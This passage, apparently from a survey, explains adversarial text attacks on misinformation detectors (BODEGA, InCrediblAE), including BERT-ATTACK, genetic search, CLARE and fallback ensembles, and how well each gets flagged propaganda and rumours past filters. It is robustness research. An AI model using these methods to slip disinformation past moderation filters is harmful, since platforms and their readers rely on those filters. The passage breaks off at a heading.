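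Some attacks also change the number of words. BAE, which like BERT-ATTACK gets its candidates from BERT, can insert new words as well as replace existing ones. CLARE, the attack in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), has three possible actions at position i, each of which puts a new word z into the text:

- Replace: x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ z xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ
- Insert: x₁ … xᵢ z xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ
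- Merge: x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ z xᵢ₊₂ … xₙ

Replacing a word keeps the text the same length, inserting adds one word, and merging turns two neighbouring words into one. In the invented headline about a Ukrainian power plant, a merge could turn "power plant" into "reactor". CLARE puts a mask where the new word should go and has a masked language model fill it in. According to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), this model is RoBERTa. CLARE narrows down the suggestions with a similarity measure, then chooses the word that gives the correct class the lowest probability. After doing this across the text, it selects which replacements, insertions and merges to make, and in what order.

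Merging lets an attack change fixed phrases that it couldn't alter one word at a time. Insertion is riskier for an author who wants to keep his message, because adding a single word such as "allegedly" can weaken it considerably.

### Rewriting whole sentences

SCPN rewrites the whole text. Its developers trained a network to paraphrase, using sentence pairs they produced by machine translation between English and Czech. In BODEGA, SCPN submitted about 12 texts per example. Of the eight attacks tested there, only SCPN doesn't use the victim's score, so a paraphrase that almost succeeds doesn't help it find a better one.

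SCPN nevertheless looks strong if one counts only changed decisions. In the results of Przybyła and colleagues, it changed 92% of BERT's decisions on hyperpartisan news, almost as many as BERT-ATTACK (96%). The BODEGA score, which multiplies success by similarity in meaning and in characters, was 0.00. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1, the successful paraphrases averaged 0.08 for similarity in meaning and 0.02 for similarity in characters. Multiplying the three averages gives a rough idea of the score:

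0.92 × 0.08 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0015

The low character score suggests that SCPN returned something far shorter than the article, perhaps a sentence or two, because even two unrelated English texts of the same length usually share more than 2% of their characters in the right order. On the single sentences of the propaganda task, which resemble SCPN's training data, it scored 0.46 for characters and 0.36 for meaning against BERT. These scores are still too low for a usable paraphrase in most cases.

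Fact checking shows how an attack that ruins a text can still be counted as changing the decision. After SCPN rewrote the claims and evidence, the smaller Gemma model changed its decision on all the refuted claims it had originally flagged, but on only 51% of all claims, which is about the share of claims in this domain that are refuted. The simplest explanation is that the model labelled almost every rewritten pair as credible. SCPN had destroyed the contradiction between claim and evidence that the model was supposed to detect.

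These results count against SCPN, a 2018 paraphraser that works without feedback, but they are weak evidence about paraphrasing in general. TREPAT, a later attack, uses a language model to suggest rewordings and applies them piece by piece.

### Where a search gets stuck

Greedy attacks are cheap. The ranking takes one query per word, and after that the attack pays only for the candidates it tests. Their weakness is that they judge each edit on its own and never undo one. Suppose that a text has a score of 0.90 and the threshold is 0.50. Three edits are available, with these made-up effects:

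| Edits applied | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 |
| C | 0.85 |
| A and B | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.45 |
| A, B and C | 0.55 |

A greedy attack picks A, then adds C and finally B, and ends at a score of 0.55 with the text still blocked. B and C without A would have got the text past the filter, but the attack could not undo A once it had picked it.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the best k versions at every step and extending all of them. With k = 2, it would keep A and B after the first round and find B and C in the second. With k = 1, it is the same as greedy search. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to k. Beam search can still get stuck if all k versions share the same bad edit. HotFlip, one of the attacks Morris and colleagues describe, combines beam search with gradients and so needs access to the victim's weights. BeamAttack, an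 entry in the InCrediblAE competition, applies beam search to word replacements in BODEGA's grey-box setting.

The Genetic attack, which Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, imitates evolution. It creates a population of versions of the text with different word replacements and gives those with the best scores the greatest chance of producing offspring. Each offspring combines words from two parents, so it can contain replacements from different versions, and then has another word replaced. The cycle repeats until one version changes the classifier's decision.

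This freedom requires many queries. According to Li and colleagues, the genetic attack used 6,493 queries on an average film review and took 2,582 seconds, while BERT-ATTACK used 454 queries and took 16 seconds. Some of the genetic attack's work is repeated because the same versions of a text keep turning up. Morris and colleagues made the attack five times as fast by storing results they had already computed. In a long article, most replacements affect words that hardly influence the decision, so the population may make little progress before the attack reaches its limit.

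SememePSO uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on the movement of a flock. Each "particle" is a version of the text, and its "velocity" is the probability that it will change further. Each particle moves towards its own best version so far and the best version found by any particle. The replacement words come from HowNet, a database that breaks down word meanings into basic units called sememes. The search gets stuck when all the particles gather around the same mediocre version. In BODEGA, SememePSO used far fewer queries than Genetic on news articles (309 against 1,741), but it changed 40% of decisions, compared with 81% for Genetic. The lower query count seems to come from stopping without success on many articles rather than from a faster search.

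### BODEGA's comparison of eight attacks

The table below compares eight of these attacks, tested under the same conditions in 2024. It gives each attack's average untargeted BODEGA score over the benchmark's four victim classifiers, calculated from the results of Przybyła and colleagues. The average number of queries per text is in brackets.

| Attack | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
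|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.56 (910) | 0.46 (76) | 0.57 (153) | 0.25 (860) |
| Genetic | 0.38 (1,741) | 0.49 (887) | 0.52 (846) | 0.24 (2,605) |
| PWWS | 0.37 (2,052) | 0.46 (132) | 0.48 (226) | 0.21 (1,107) |
| TextFooler | 0.34 (793) | 0.41 (62) | 0.46 (110) | 0.18 (654) |
| SememePSO | 0.19 (309) | 0.41 (100) | 0.44 (145) | 0.12 (330) |
| BAE | 0.36 (589) | 0.14 (33) | 0.35 (79) | 0.10 (311) |
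| DeepWordBug | 0.25 (391) | 0.20 (27) | 0.26 (54) | 0.13 (236) |
| SCPN | 0.00 (12) | 0.11 (12) | 0.07 (12) | 0.01 (11) |

BERT-ATTACK has the highest score on every task except propaganda, and its lead is widest on news, where it changed 90% of decisions while leaving the articles 97% identical in characters. A long article has many words to try replacing, and BERT-ATTACK ranks them to find the few that most affect the decision. Articles also tend to repeat their message, so a few odd words do little to change the overall meaning.

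Propaganda sentences are short, so each replacement changes a larger share of the text, and an attack soon runs out of words that the classifier relies on. However, there are few enough combinations of replacements for a broad search to work well. Genetic changed 84% of decisions on these sentences, compared with 72% for BERT-ATTACK. Its edits damaged the text slightly more, so its BODEGA score is only 0.03 higher. It also needed almost twelve times as many queries, which might be more than an author could send to a real filter.

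DeepWordBug preserves texts best and has one of the lowest success rates. When it succeeded on a propaganda sentence, it left about 96% of the characters unchanged. That is about five edits in a sentence of some 130 characters, far fewer than the 30 that Gao and colleagues allowed. With so few edits, it changed only 26% of decisions in this domain.

BAE changed only 21% of decisions on propaganda, which is harder to explain because its design is so similar to BERT-ATTACK's. BODEGA's developers attribute such gaps to small differences in implementation but don't identify them. BAE also submitted less than half as many versions per sentence, so it may have run out of candidates sooner.

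All eight attacks did poorly on rumours. A thread contains many posts, and several may support the same decision, so an attack has to alter more of the text. BERT learned to predict words from well-formed prose, so it may have trouble with tweets. BODEGA's automatic measure of meaning may have the same problem, so the low scores could partly reflect poor measurement.

The ranking also depends on the victim and the attacker's goal. Genetic narrowly beats BERT-ATTACK in fact checking (0.61 to 0.60) and rumours (0.32 to 0.29), but only against the BiLSTM. The order changes more in targeted attacks on rumours, where Przybyła and colleagues found that DeepWordBug scored highest against the BiLSTM, with 0.62 to BERT-ATTACK's 0.43. It got 91% of the flagged rumours past the classifier, although it had changed only 24% of decisions in the untargeted test on the same domain. The BiLSTM evidently flagged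 these threads on such thin evidence that a few misspellings could change its decision. DeepWordBug also came first against BERT, with 0.39 to 0.30, but BERT-ATTACK was well ahead against both Gemma models.

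## What counts as a successful attack?

An attack has to change the classifier's decision while keeping the text close to the original. These goals tend to conflict because an attack can change more decisions when it may alter more of the text, and almost any decision when it may rewrite everything. Researchers therefore need a rule for weighing changed decisions against damage to the text before they can say which of two attacks is better.

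The usual rule fixes the permitted damage and measures how often the classifier fails. The researcher picks a similarity measure and a minimum value ε, rejects every altered text below the minimum, and reports how much accuracy the victim loses:

accuracy on original texts − accuracy on altered texts, where sim(x, x*) ≥ ε for every altered text

Gao and colleagues set a minimum of this kind when they limited DeepWordBug to 30 edits per text. Przybyła and colleagues set no minimum for BODEGA because they saw no easy way to choose ε. The minimum should guarantee that the original label still applies, but nobody knows how many words an attack can swap in a genuine news report before the report stops being credible. The number surely differs between a long article and a one-sentence claim.

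The choice of ε, the minimum similarity, can also determine which attack ranks higher. Suppose attack A changes 60 of 100 decisions, each time with a similarity of 0.75, and attack B changes 40 with a similarity of 0.85. If ε is 0.7, A has 60 successes and B has 40. If ε is 0.8, A has none and B still has 40.

BODEGA counts an altered text only if it changes the classifier's decision, and weights it by its similarity to the original instead of requiring a minimum similarity. In the invented example, A would score 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 and B would score 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34.

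This rule also has a drawback, because ten texts with a similarity of 0.3 now add as much to an attack's score as three perfect ones, although a text altered that heavily is probably useless to its author. The older rule would have excluded all ten with any sensible minimum similarity. Przybyła and colleagues themselves think that measures of lost accuracy may be worth investigating, but only after annotators have established how much change is acceptable in each domain.

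### The three factors of the BODEGA score

For an original text x and its altered version x*, the score is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

BODEGA(x, x*) = Con(x, x*) · Sem(x, x*) · Char(x, x*)

The confusion score, Con, is 1 if f(x*) ≠ f(x) and 0 otherwise. It depends only on whether the classifier's score crosses the threshold. When "Given" replaced "Despite" in the sentence about the hysteria of the left, the propaganda score fell to about 0.45, which counts as much as a fall to 0.01. If the operator had set the threshold at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the filter would still have flagged the sentence and the confusion score would have been 0.

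The semantic score, Sem, comes from BLEURT, a neural network that scores how closely a machine-generated sentence matches a reference sentence. Identical sentences score about 1 and unrelated ones about 0, and BODEGA clips scores to that range. BLEURT's training data included contradictions, so the score should fall when a small edit, such as an added "not", reverses a sentence's meaning. Przybyła and colleagues also tried SBERT cross-encoders and BERTScore, and found no decisive evidence that any of the three was best.

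BLEURT compares single sentences, so BODEGA splits a longer text into sentences, matches each original sentence with the most similar altered one, and averages the scores. For fact-checking, it splits the text only into evidence and claim. In both cases, averaging reduces the effect of a damaging edit on the score. If an attack reverses the meaning of one sentence in a 30-sentence article and the other 29 score 1, the average can't fall below about 0.97. If the attack leaves the evidence unchanged and the evidence scores 1, the average can't fall below 0.5, however badly the attack distorts the claim.

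BLEURT probably scores even unchanged sentences somewhat below 1. DeepWordBug altered less than 1% of the characters in news articles and about 4% in propaganda sentences, yet its average semantic scores were almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.79. If unchanged sentences scored 1, the average for news should be clearly higher than the average for propaganda.

The character score, Char, uses the edit distance, lev, and divides it by the length of the longer text:

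Char(x, x*) = 1 − lev(x, x*) / max(|x|, |x*|)

Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six edits: delete three letters, replace a fourth with "G", keep the "i", replace "t" with "v", keep the "e" and add "n". The original sentence has 131 characters, so

Char = 1 − 6/131 ≈ 0.95

The BODEGA score of this altered sentence is therefore 0.95 times its semantic score. For example, if the pair's BLEURT score were 0.80, the BODEGA score would be 0.76.

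In an article of 5,000 characters, the same six edits would give a character score of 0.999. The character score therefore does little to separate word-replacing attacks on news, but it matters for short texts. It also doesn't measure meaning. In the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!", changing "approaching" to "coming" takes seven edits and gives 0.90, while inserting "not" takes four, including the space, and gives 0.94. Inserting "not" scores higher even though it reverses the headline's meaning, which "coming" preserves, and only the semantic score can correct this. Przybyła and colleagues include the character score for attacks that rely on visual similarity, such as homoglyph substitution.

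### From single texts to a published result

The published BODEGA score of an attack is an average over the whole attack set, with a score of 0 for every text on which the attack failed. The published semantic and character scores are averages over only the texts where the classifier's decision changed. Multiplying these two averages by the success rate therefore gives roughly the BODEGA score.

The winning entry in InCrediblAE provides an example. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, describe how their team, OpenFact, combined several attack methods. Against BERT on hyperpartisan news, the team changed practically every decision, with average similarities of 0.92 in meaning and 0.99 in characters:

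1.00 × 0.92 × 0.99 ≈ 0.91

This matches the score in the competition overview by Przybyła and colleagues. BERT-ATTACK, a reference method, scored 0.96 × 0.64 × 0.97 ≈ 0.60 against the same victim. It changed nearly as many decisions as OpenFact, so most of the gap comes from the semantic score.

Multiplying the average factors doesn't give the exact score, because an average of products generally differs from a product of averages. For BeamAttack on propaganda against the hardened RoBERTa model, the published factors give 0.97 × 0.55 × 0.79 ≈ 0.42, but the published score is 0.45, a gap too large to come from rounding. The score is higher because texts that keep more of their characters also tend to keep more of their meaning.

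Very different attacks can also get the same score. On rumours, Przybyła and colleagues gave DeepWordBug and TextFooler the same untargeted score of 0.16 against BERT. DeepWordBug changed 23% of decisions with a semantic score of 0.70, while TextFooler changed 41% with a semantic score of 0.43. Whether an author would prefer the higher success rate or the better-preserved meaning depends on what he wants to publish, so the separate factors are more informative than their product.

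### Changed decisions and evasions

Because the confusion score ignores the true label y, an untargeted attack gets credit for four different events:

| True label | Original decision | New decision | Result, if the label still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-credible | Flagged | Passed | The text evades the filter |
| Credible | Passed | Flagged | The filter now flags a harmless text |
| Non-credible | Passed | Flagged | The filter catches a text it had missed |
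| Credible | Flagged | Passed | The filter releases a text it had wrongly flagged |

Someone who spreads propaganda wants only the first of these. The last two correct the classifier's mistakes. A targeted attack therefore uses only texts that meet the condition y = f(x) = 1, as given in *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024).

That paper presents XARELLO, an attack program that learns from earlier attempts, and the formula that guides its learning shows how symmetrical the untargeted goal is. As long as the decision hasn't changed, the program receives this reward after replacing a word:

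reward = [s(new version) − s(previous version)] · [1 − 2f(x)]

If the victim flagged the original text, f(x) is 1 and the second bracket is −1, so the program gains by lowering the non-credibility score. If the victim passed the original, the second bracket is +1, so the program gains by raising that score.

Untargeted attacks are still useful because they test whether a classifier's decisions are stable in general, and because they use the whole attack set. For propaganda, a targeted attack can use at most 123 sentences, so a success rate of 79% has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points.

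### How many changed decisions must be evasions?

InCrediblAE ranked its teams by untargeted scores. The published confusion rates don't show how many of the changed texts were non-credible, but the class sizes set a lower limit. Let N₀ be the number of credible texts in an attack set, N₁ the number of non-credible ones and c the confusion rate. Even if the attack changed the decision on every credible text, the remaining changes must have come from non-credible texts, so the share of those that changed is at least

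max(0, c · (N₀ + N₁) − N₀) / N₁

According to Lewoniewski and colleagues, the propaganda set has 293 credible and 123 non-credible sentences. BERT-ATTACK changed 70% of BERT's decisions on it, or about 291. Because this is fewer than 293, all of them could in principle be credible sentences that BERT now flagged, with no evasion. OpenFact changed 97%, or about 404, so at least 111 of the 123 non-credible sentences (about 90%) must be among them.

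The table below shows the same calculation for all five domains, with BERT as the victim. The "minimum" columns are calculated limits, and the "measured" column gives BODEGA's targeted results for BERT-ATTACK. BODEGA has no COVID-19 domain.

| Domain | Credible / non-credible | BERT-ATTACK: confusion | Minimum | Measured | OpenFact: confusion | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 198 / 202 | 0.96 | 92% | 95% | 1.00 | 100% |
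| Propaganda | 293 / 123 | 0.70 | 0% | 79% | 0.97 | 90% |
| Fact checking | 200 / 205 | 0.77 | 55% | 62% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Rumours | 279 / 136 | 0.44 | 0% | 69% | 0.78 | 33% |
| COVID-19 | 315 / 280 | 0.74 | 45% | – | 0.91 | 81% |

The calculation assumes that the confusion rate covers every text in the set. Because the published rates have only two decimals, the limits could be off by up to about two percentage points. The limits also cover changes in both directions, including any non-credible text that BERT first missed and then flagged, so the number of evasions may be lower. In the propaganda domain, about 12 sentences kept their original decision under OpenFact's attack. If BERT correctly flagged 79 of the 123 propaganda sentences before the attack (an assumed recall of 64%), at least 67 of those got past it afterward.

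The measured column shows that the worst case doesn't hold for BERT-ATTACK. It got 79% of the correctly flagged propaganda past BERT, although its untargeted rate of 70% was compatible with no evasion. It also got 69% of the correctly flagged rumours past BERT, while changing only 44% of decisions overall. In both domains, the untargeted rate understated how often flagged text got through. The competition overview has no targeted results for the teams, so OpenFact's untargeted rate of 78% on rumours shows only that at least about a third of the correctly flagged rumours got through.

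### BODEGA's targeted and untargeted results

Przybyła and colleagues ran all eight attacks on all four victims, in both untargeted and targeted form. The table gives the highest BODEGA score any attack reached, with the untargeted score before the slash and the targeted score after it.

| Victim | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.62 |
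| BERT | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.20 / 0.39 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.41 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.44 |

Getting flagged rumours past a classifier is clearly easier than changing its decisions in general. The same is true of propaganda, except against BERT, where the scores are equal. For fact checking, these targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones against every victim classifier. They are also harder on news, except against Gemma 2B. The paper's summary names BERT as the exception on news, but its figures don't support that.

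Przybyła and colleagues don't explain the pattern. In the propaganda and rumour domains, only about 30% of the texts are non-credible, so a classifier may label texts "credible" by default and need a definite signal, such as a loaded word, to do otherwise. An attack that removes the signal returns the classifier to its default. In fact checking, the classifier should pass a claim only if the evidence supports it. Almost any damage to the text can break the match between claim and evidence, but making a contradicted claim appear supported takes a more specific change.

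DeepWordBug's results in fact checking fit this explanation. It changed 53% of BERT's decisions in the untargeted test, or about 215 of 405, but got only 27% of the correctly flagged claims past BERT. Since there are only 205 refuted claims, at most about 55 of the changes were evasions, and at least 160, or roughly three quarters, were not. BERT makes few mistakes in this domain, so most of these 160 were probably true claims that it passed at first and flagged once they contained a misspelling. If an attack misspells a name in the claim, the claim may no longer seem to match the evidence. A platform would have reason to worry about these false alarms, but they don't let false claims through.

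The untargeted test can also understate how well an attack works against a filter, as it did for BERT-ATTACK on rumours. Against Gemma 7B, the attack changed 52% of decisions in the untargeted test, but in the targeted test it got 100% of correctly flagged rumours through, rounded to the nearest per cent.

The definition of success also affects comparisons between victims. In fact checking, the best untargeted attack scored 0.53 against BERT and 0.58 against Gemma 7B, so the two look about equally vulnerable. The best targeted scores were 0.41 and 0.52, a much larger gap, with BERT the less vulnerable. The targeted scores are the relevant ones for a platform that wants to keep false claims out.

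### When the classifier's new answer is correct

All these scores are valid only if the correct label stays the same after the text is altered. In one of BODEGA's published examples, the correct label changes. The evidence describes *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a 1986 film, and the original claim calls it an American film from 1986. BERT-ATTACK changed the year in the claim to 1987, which contradicts the evidence, and the BiLSTM changed its decision.

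BODEGA keeps the label "credible" for the altered claim, although the evidence now refutes it. If the BiLSTM correctly accepted the original claim, it was also correct to reject the altered one. (If it wrongly rejected the original, it then wrongly accepted the altered one.) The benchmark still counts the attack as successful, with a character score above 0.99. The example is among the 20 highest-scoring alterations that BERT-ATTACK produced against the BiLSTM in this domain.

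Restricting the test to targeted attacks doesn't solve the problem. Lewoniewski and colleagues found that one of their own attacks turned the false claim "Grease did not have a soundtrack" into the true claim "Grease did include a soundtrack". A filter that flagged the first and passed the second would be right both times, but a targeted test would count the change as an evasion. An attacker who wanted to deny that the film had a soundtrack would have published the opposite claim.

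A strict definition needs the true label of the altered text as well, written here as y*. An attack on a non-credible text then succeeds only if

y = f(x) = 1, f(x*) = 0 and y* = 1

Automatic scoring can't check the last condition, so it relies on high similarity instead. Przybyła and colleagues defend this as practical, because annotators would otherwise have to relabel the altered texts in every evaluation. They also acknowledge that an ideal measure would weight the same edit differently depending on the kind of text. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) keeps the BODEGA score but adds human judges, because the automatic measures had agreed poorly with people's judgements in InCrediblAE.

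### Why queries are not part of the score

BODEGA records the average number of queries per text, including texts on which the attack fails, but leaves it out of the score. Services differ widely in how many submissions they allow, so a fixed penalty per query would suit only some filters. An attacker who knows the training data could also train a surrogate classifier and query it without limit. The paper on language-model attacks instead generally stops each attack after 50 queries, because estimates of how often social networks let a user post range from 10 to 100 times a day.

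On propaganda, Genetic scored slightly higher than BERT-ATTACK but needed many times as many queries, which the score alone doesn't show. Query counts can also mislead when they come from different attacks. In BODEGA's comparison of the best propaganda attacks on the BiLSTM, the number of queries fell from 782 in the untargeted test to 50 in the targeted test, mostly because BERT-ATTACK replaced Genetic as the best attack. BERT-ATTACK's own count fell only from 61 to 50.

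InCrediblAE asked teams to submit query counts along with their altered texts, but ranked the teams by BODEGA score alone. Lewoniewski and colleagues took first place without submitting query counts, which they had trouble recording for their methods.

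## How are several attacks combined, and what does that add?

No attack came first everywhere in BODEGA's comparison, so someone who relies on a single attack will sometimes pick the wrong one. Several researchers have therefore used attacks together. They call the result an "ensemble", but they use that word for at least four procedures:

- In a fallback sequence, the attacker runs one attack on every text and a second one only on the texts where the first failed.
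- In a choice per task, the attacker compares several attacks on, say, rumours and then uses the best one for all rumours.
- In a choice per text, the attacker runs every attack on every text and keeps the best result for each.
- In an attack on several surrogates, the attacker uses one method against a group of classifiers of their own, hoping that a text that fools the whole group will also fool a filter they can't query.

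Only the first three are attack ensembles in the sense that they use several methods on the same texts. An attack that mixes different edits in one search, as CLARE does, is still a single attack. Filter operators can also use ensembles of classifiers as a defence, but *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) warns that a transferable attack may fool several members at once.

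### One attack on several surrogates

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) examined which surrogates are worth attacking by training 63 classifiers and measuring how often a text altered to fool one also fooled another. In news topic classification, texts that PWWS altered to fool an LSTM (a one-directional relative of the BiLSTM) fooled other LSTM-type classifiers 45% of the time, but BERT-type ones only 19% of the time. How a classifier splits text into tokens affected transfer more than its architecture, word vectors or depth did.

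Attacking a group of surrogates is simple once the attacker has chosen them. The attacker averages their outputs and treats the average as the output of one victim. To choose the group, Yuan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that looks for the set S with the highest value of

f(S) = (1/|T|) · Σₜ maxₛ minₐ r(s, t, a)

Here t is a target classifier in the pool T, s is a surrogate in S other than t, and a is an attack method, either PWWS or Genetic. The rate r(s, t, a) is the share of texts altered against s with attack a that also fool t. For each target, the formula takes the lower of each surrogate's two transfer rates and picks the surrogate for which it is highest. A group therefore scores well if it has a suitable surrogate for every kind of target, while six near-copies of one good surrogate would score little better than that surrogate alone. The groups found this way mostly transferred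 better than those a senior researcher had picked by hand. Adding surrogates beyond six brought diminishing gains.

Yuan and colleagues then distilled a group of six into replacement rules, such as changing "average" to "mediocre" in a positive film review. The attacker applies the strongest rules first and may change up to 30% of the words, without querying the victim classifier. Averaged over the 63 classifiers, the rules had a success rate of 69.0% on the news items, about the same as PWWS (69.1%), which needed 176 queries per text. Against the BERT-type classifiers, their success rate was only 33.0%, compared with 65.5% for Genetic, which used 498 queries.

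The 69% average is somewhat inflated because the 63 classifiers include the six surrogates. The attacker also had the victims' training data, and changing 30% of the words is far more than most attacks in BODEGA need on a long text. A test on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, was more demanding in that it used three classifiers from outside the pool. The rules fooled them 68% to 74% of the time, about as often as TextFooler did with some 24 queries. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which proposes a rival method, nevertheless says such rules have a low success rate because they ignore differences in meaning between texts. That judgement fits the result for BERT-type classifiers better than the overall average.

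### Keeping the worst case for the classifier

An attacker who can query the victim doesn't have to guess which attack will work, because he can run them all. In research on images this has become a common way to test defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image. Three of them use the classifier's gradients and one, Square Attack, uses only its scores. A classifier gets credit only for images on which every attack fails:

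robust accuracy = share of images that the classifier labels correctly and that none of the four attacks gets it to mislabel

Croce and Hein give two reasons for using attacks that work differently, and one classifier in their results illustrates both. It labelled 79.28% of unaltered images correctly. An attack called FAB did not reduce that figure at all, so anyone who tested the classifier with FAB alone would have thought it perfectly robust. The other three attacks reduced its accuracy to 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%. When an image counted as misclassified if at least one attack succeeded on it, accuracy was 18.50%, lower than under any single attack, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

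Combining attacks helps mostly by protecting the tester against a bad choice of attack. In Croce and Hein's main results, which cover 46 classifiers, accuracy under the combined attacks is never more than about 2.2 percentage points below accuracy under the best single attack. A tester who always knew the best attack in advance would gain little from the other three, but nobody knows this. The developers of the defences evidently didn't know which attack was best, since accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than they had reported for all but one of 49 classifiers, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them.

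In this test, all attacks have to keep within the same maximum change ε, so it doesn't matter which of several successful images the tester keeps. BODEGA sets no such limit for texts. A version of the rule for text therefore has to compare the successful alterations, and the natural way is to keep the one with the highest BODEGA score:

combined score = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxₐ BODEGA(xᵢ, xᵢ,ₐ*)

where xᵢ,ₐ* is what attack a made of text xᵢ. This score can't be lower than that of any single attack or of any fallback sequence built from the same results. The comparison itself costs no extra queries, since the attacker can compute both similarity scores on his own machine. Running every attack on every text is what makes it expensive.

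That expense is one of the complaints about AutoAttack in Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*. AutoAttack always runs the same four attacks, so a user with little computing power can't get a rough answer and a user with plenty can't get a better one. It also gives no indication of how much lower the accuracy would fall under attacks outside the four. Scionis and colleagues start from a larger pool, keep the smallest successful change that any attack finds for an image, and divide a fixed number of queries among the attacks. Their program begins with no queries for any attack, then repeatedly grants the increase with the best ratio of

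improvement in the combined result / additional queries

Some attacks received only 100 to 200 queries, although the limit was 1,000, because more queries rarely improved the result. Under one common measure of the size of a change, the selected attacks together matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 classifiers. They used 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. These queries include gradient calculations, which a grey-box attacker can't make. The same method of dividing queries among attacks would work for text if someone had measured how each attack's results improve with more queries.

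### The arithmetic of a fallback sequence

A fallback sequence saves queries by not running the second attack on texts that the first has already changed successfully. Let p₁ be the first attack's success rate and q the second attack's success rate on the texts left over. The sequence then succeeds on a share of

p = p₁ + (1 − p₁) · q

of the texts. The rate q is not the success rate p₂ that the second attack would have on the whole set. If the two attacks failed independently of each other, q would equal p₂, but a text on which the classifier's decision is very firm will tend to resist both, so q is usually lower. It can also be higher, if the second attack happens to be good at exactly what the first can't do.

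On the propaganda sentences, BERT-ATTACK alone changed 70% of BERT's decisions and Genetic alone changed 84%. Trying one attack and then, where it fails, the other would therefore succeed on at least 84% of the sentences and possibly all of them. If the two attacks failed independently, the figure would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.84 ≈ 95%.

For the queries, let Q₁ be the first attack's average over all texts and Q₂ the second attack's average over the texts it receives:

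expected queries per text = Q₁ + (1 − p₁) · Q₂

BERT-ATTACK needs about 80 queries per propaganda sentence against BERT, and Genetic needs about 962. Running BERT-ATTACK first would take roughly 80 + 0.30 × 962 ≈ 369 queries, and running Genetic first would take roughly 962 + 0.16 × 80 ≈ 975. Both estimates are probably too low, because an attack usually uses more queries than average on difficult texts.

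The order makes no difference to the success rate, provided that both attacks start from the original text and would give the same results if run again. It does affect the quality of the altered texts, because each text keeps the version from the first attack that succeeds. If s₁ and s₂ are the average similarity (in meaning times in characters) of the two attacks' successful texts, the BODEGA score of the sequence is

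p₁ · s₁ + (1 − p₁) · q · s₂

Suppose a crude attack changes 80 of 100 decisions with a similarity of 0.5 and takes 100 queries per text. A careful attack changes 60 with a similarity of 0.8 and takes 1,000 queries per text. Between them, the two attacks change 90 decisions.

| Procedure | Decisions changed | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude attack first | 90 | 0.48 | 300 |
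| Careful attack first | 90 | 0.63 | 1,040 |
| Both on every text, best result kept | 90 | 0.63 or more | 1,100 |

If the crude attack runs first, 50 texts end up with a similarity of 0.5 when the careful attack could have changed them at 0.8. A benchmark score that ignores the number of queries, such as BODEGA's, is therefore higher when the careful attack runs first. An author with a limited number of submissions might prefer to run the crude attack first.

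### How OpenFact built its entry

Lewoniewski and colleagues built their winning entry for InCrediblAE in several stages. They started with BERT-ATTACK, doubled the number of candidates per word from 36 to 72, and lowered the cut-off for candidates from 0.3 to 0.2. Averaged over the competition's five domains and three victims, these changes raised the BODEGA score from 0.43 to 0.46 and the number of queries per text from about 450 to about 670.

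Next they changed how the attack ranks words. OpenFact's version tries 36 candidates in place of each word, instead of just hiding it, and ranks the words by the largest change in the victim's score that any candidate causes. A word that the classifier relies on but that has no useful substitute no longer comes first. For a sentence of 23 words, this ranking can take 828 queries instead of 23.

The modified attack then runs its own short sequence of fallbacks, with each round accepting more damage to the text than the one before. It first replaces only the top-ranked word. If the decision doesn't change, it replaces the top two and drops the filter that had excluded some candidates. Later rounds replace more words, up to seven, and choose from longer lists of candidates. The last round has 180 candidates per word and also allows digits and punctuation marks.

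Where all the rounds failed, Lewoniewski and colleagues ran Genetic, with a population of 40 versions instead of the usual 20. They later tried a second sequence, which takes synonyms from the same kind of word vectors as TextFooler, always makes the most effective replacement first and never changes a word twice. TextFooler took over where this search failed. Finally they tried CLARE on its own. For fact checking, they report each stage's success rate, followed here by its BODEGA score:

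| Stage | BERT | BiLSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK with more candidates | 0.78 / 0.54 | 0.89 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.59 |
| New ranking and rounds, then Genetic | 0.97 / 0.66 | 1.00 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.70 |
| Synonym search, then TextFooler | 0.94 / 0.74 | 0.93 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.71 |
| CLARE alone | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.79 |

Dividing the BODEGA score by the success rate gives the average similarity of the successful texts. Against BERT, this average was 0.69 at the first stage and 0.68 at the second, so the BODEGA score rose from 0.54 to 0.66 entirely because more decisions were changed. The synonym search with TextFooler changed slightly fewer decisions, but its successful texts had an average similarity of 0.79. CLARE succeeded on every text, with an average similarity of 0.80.

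### Did combining attacks help?

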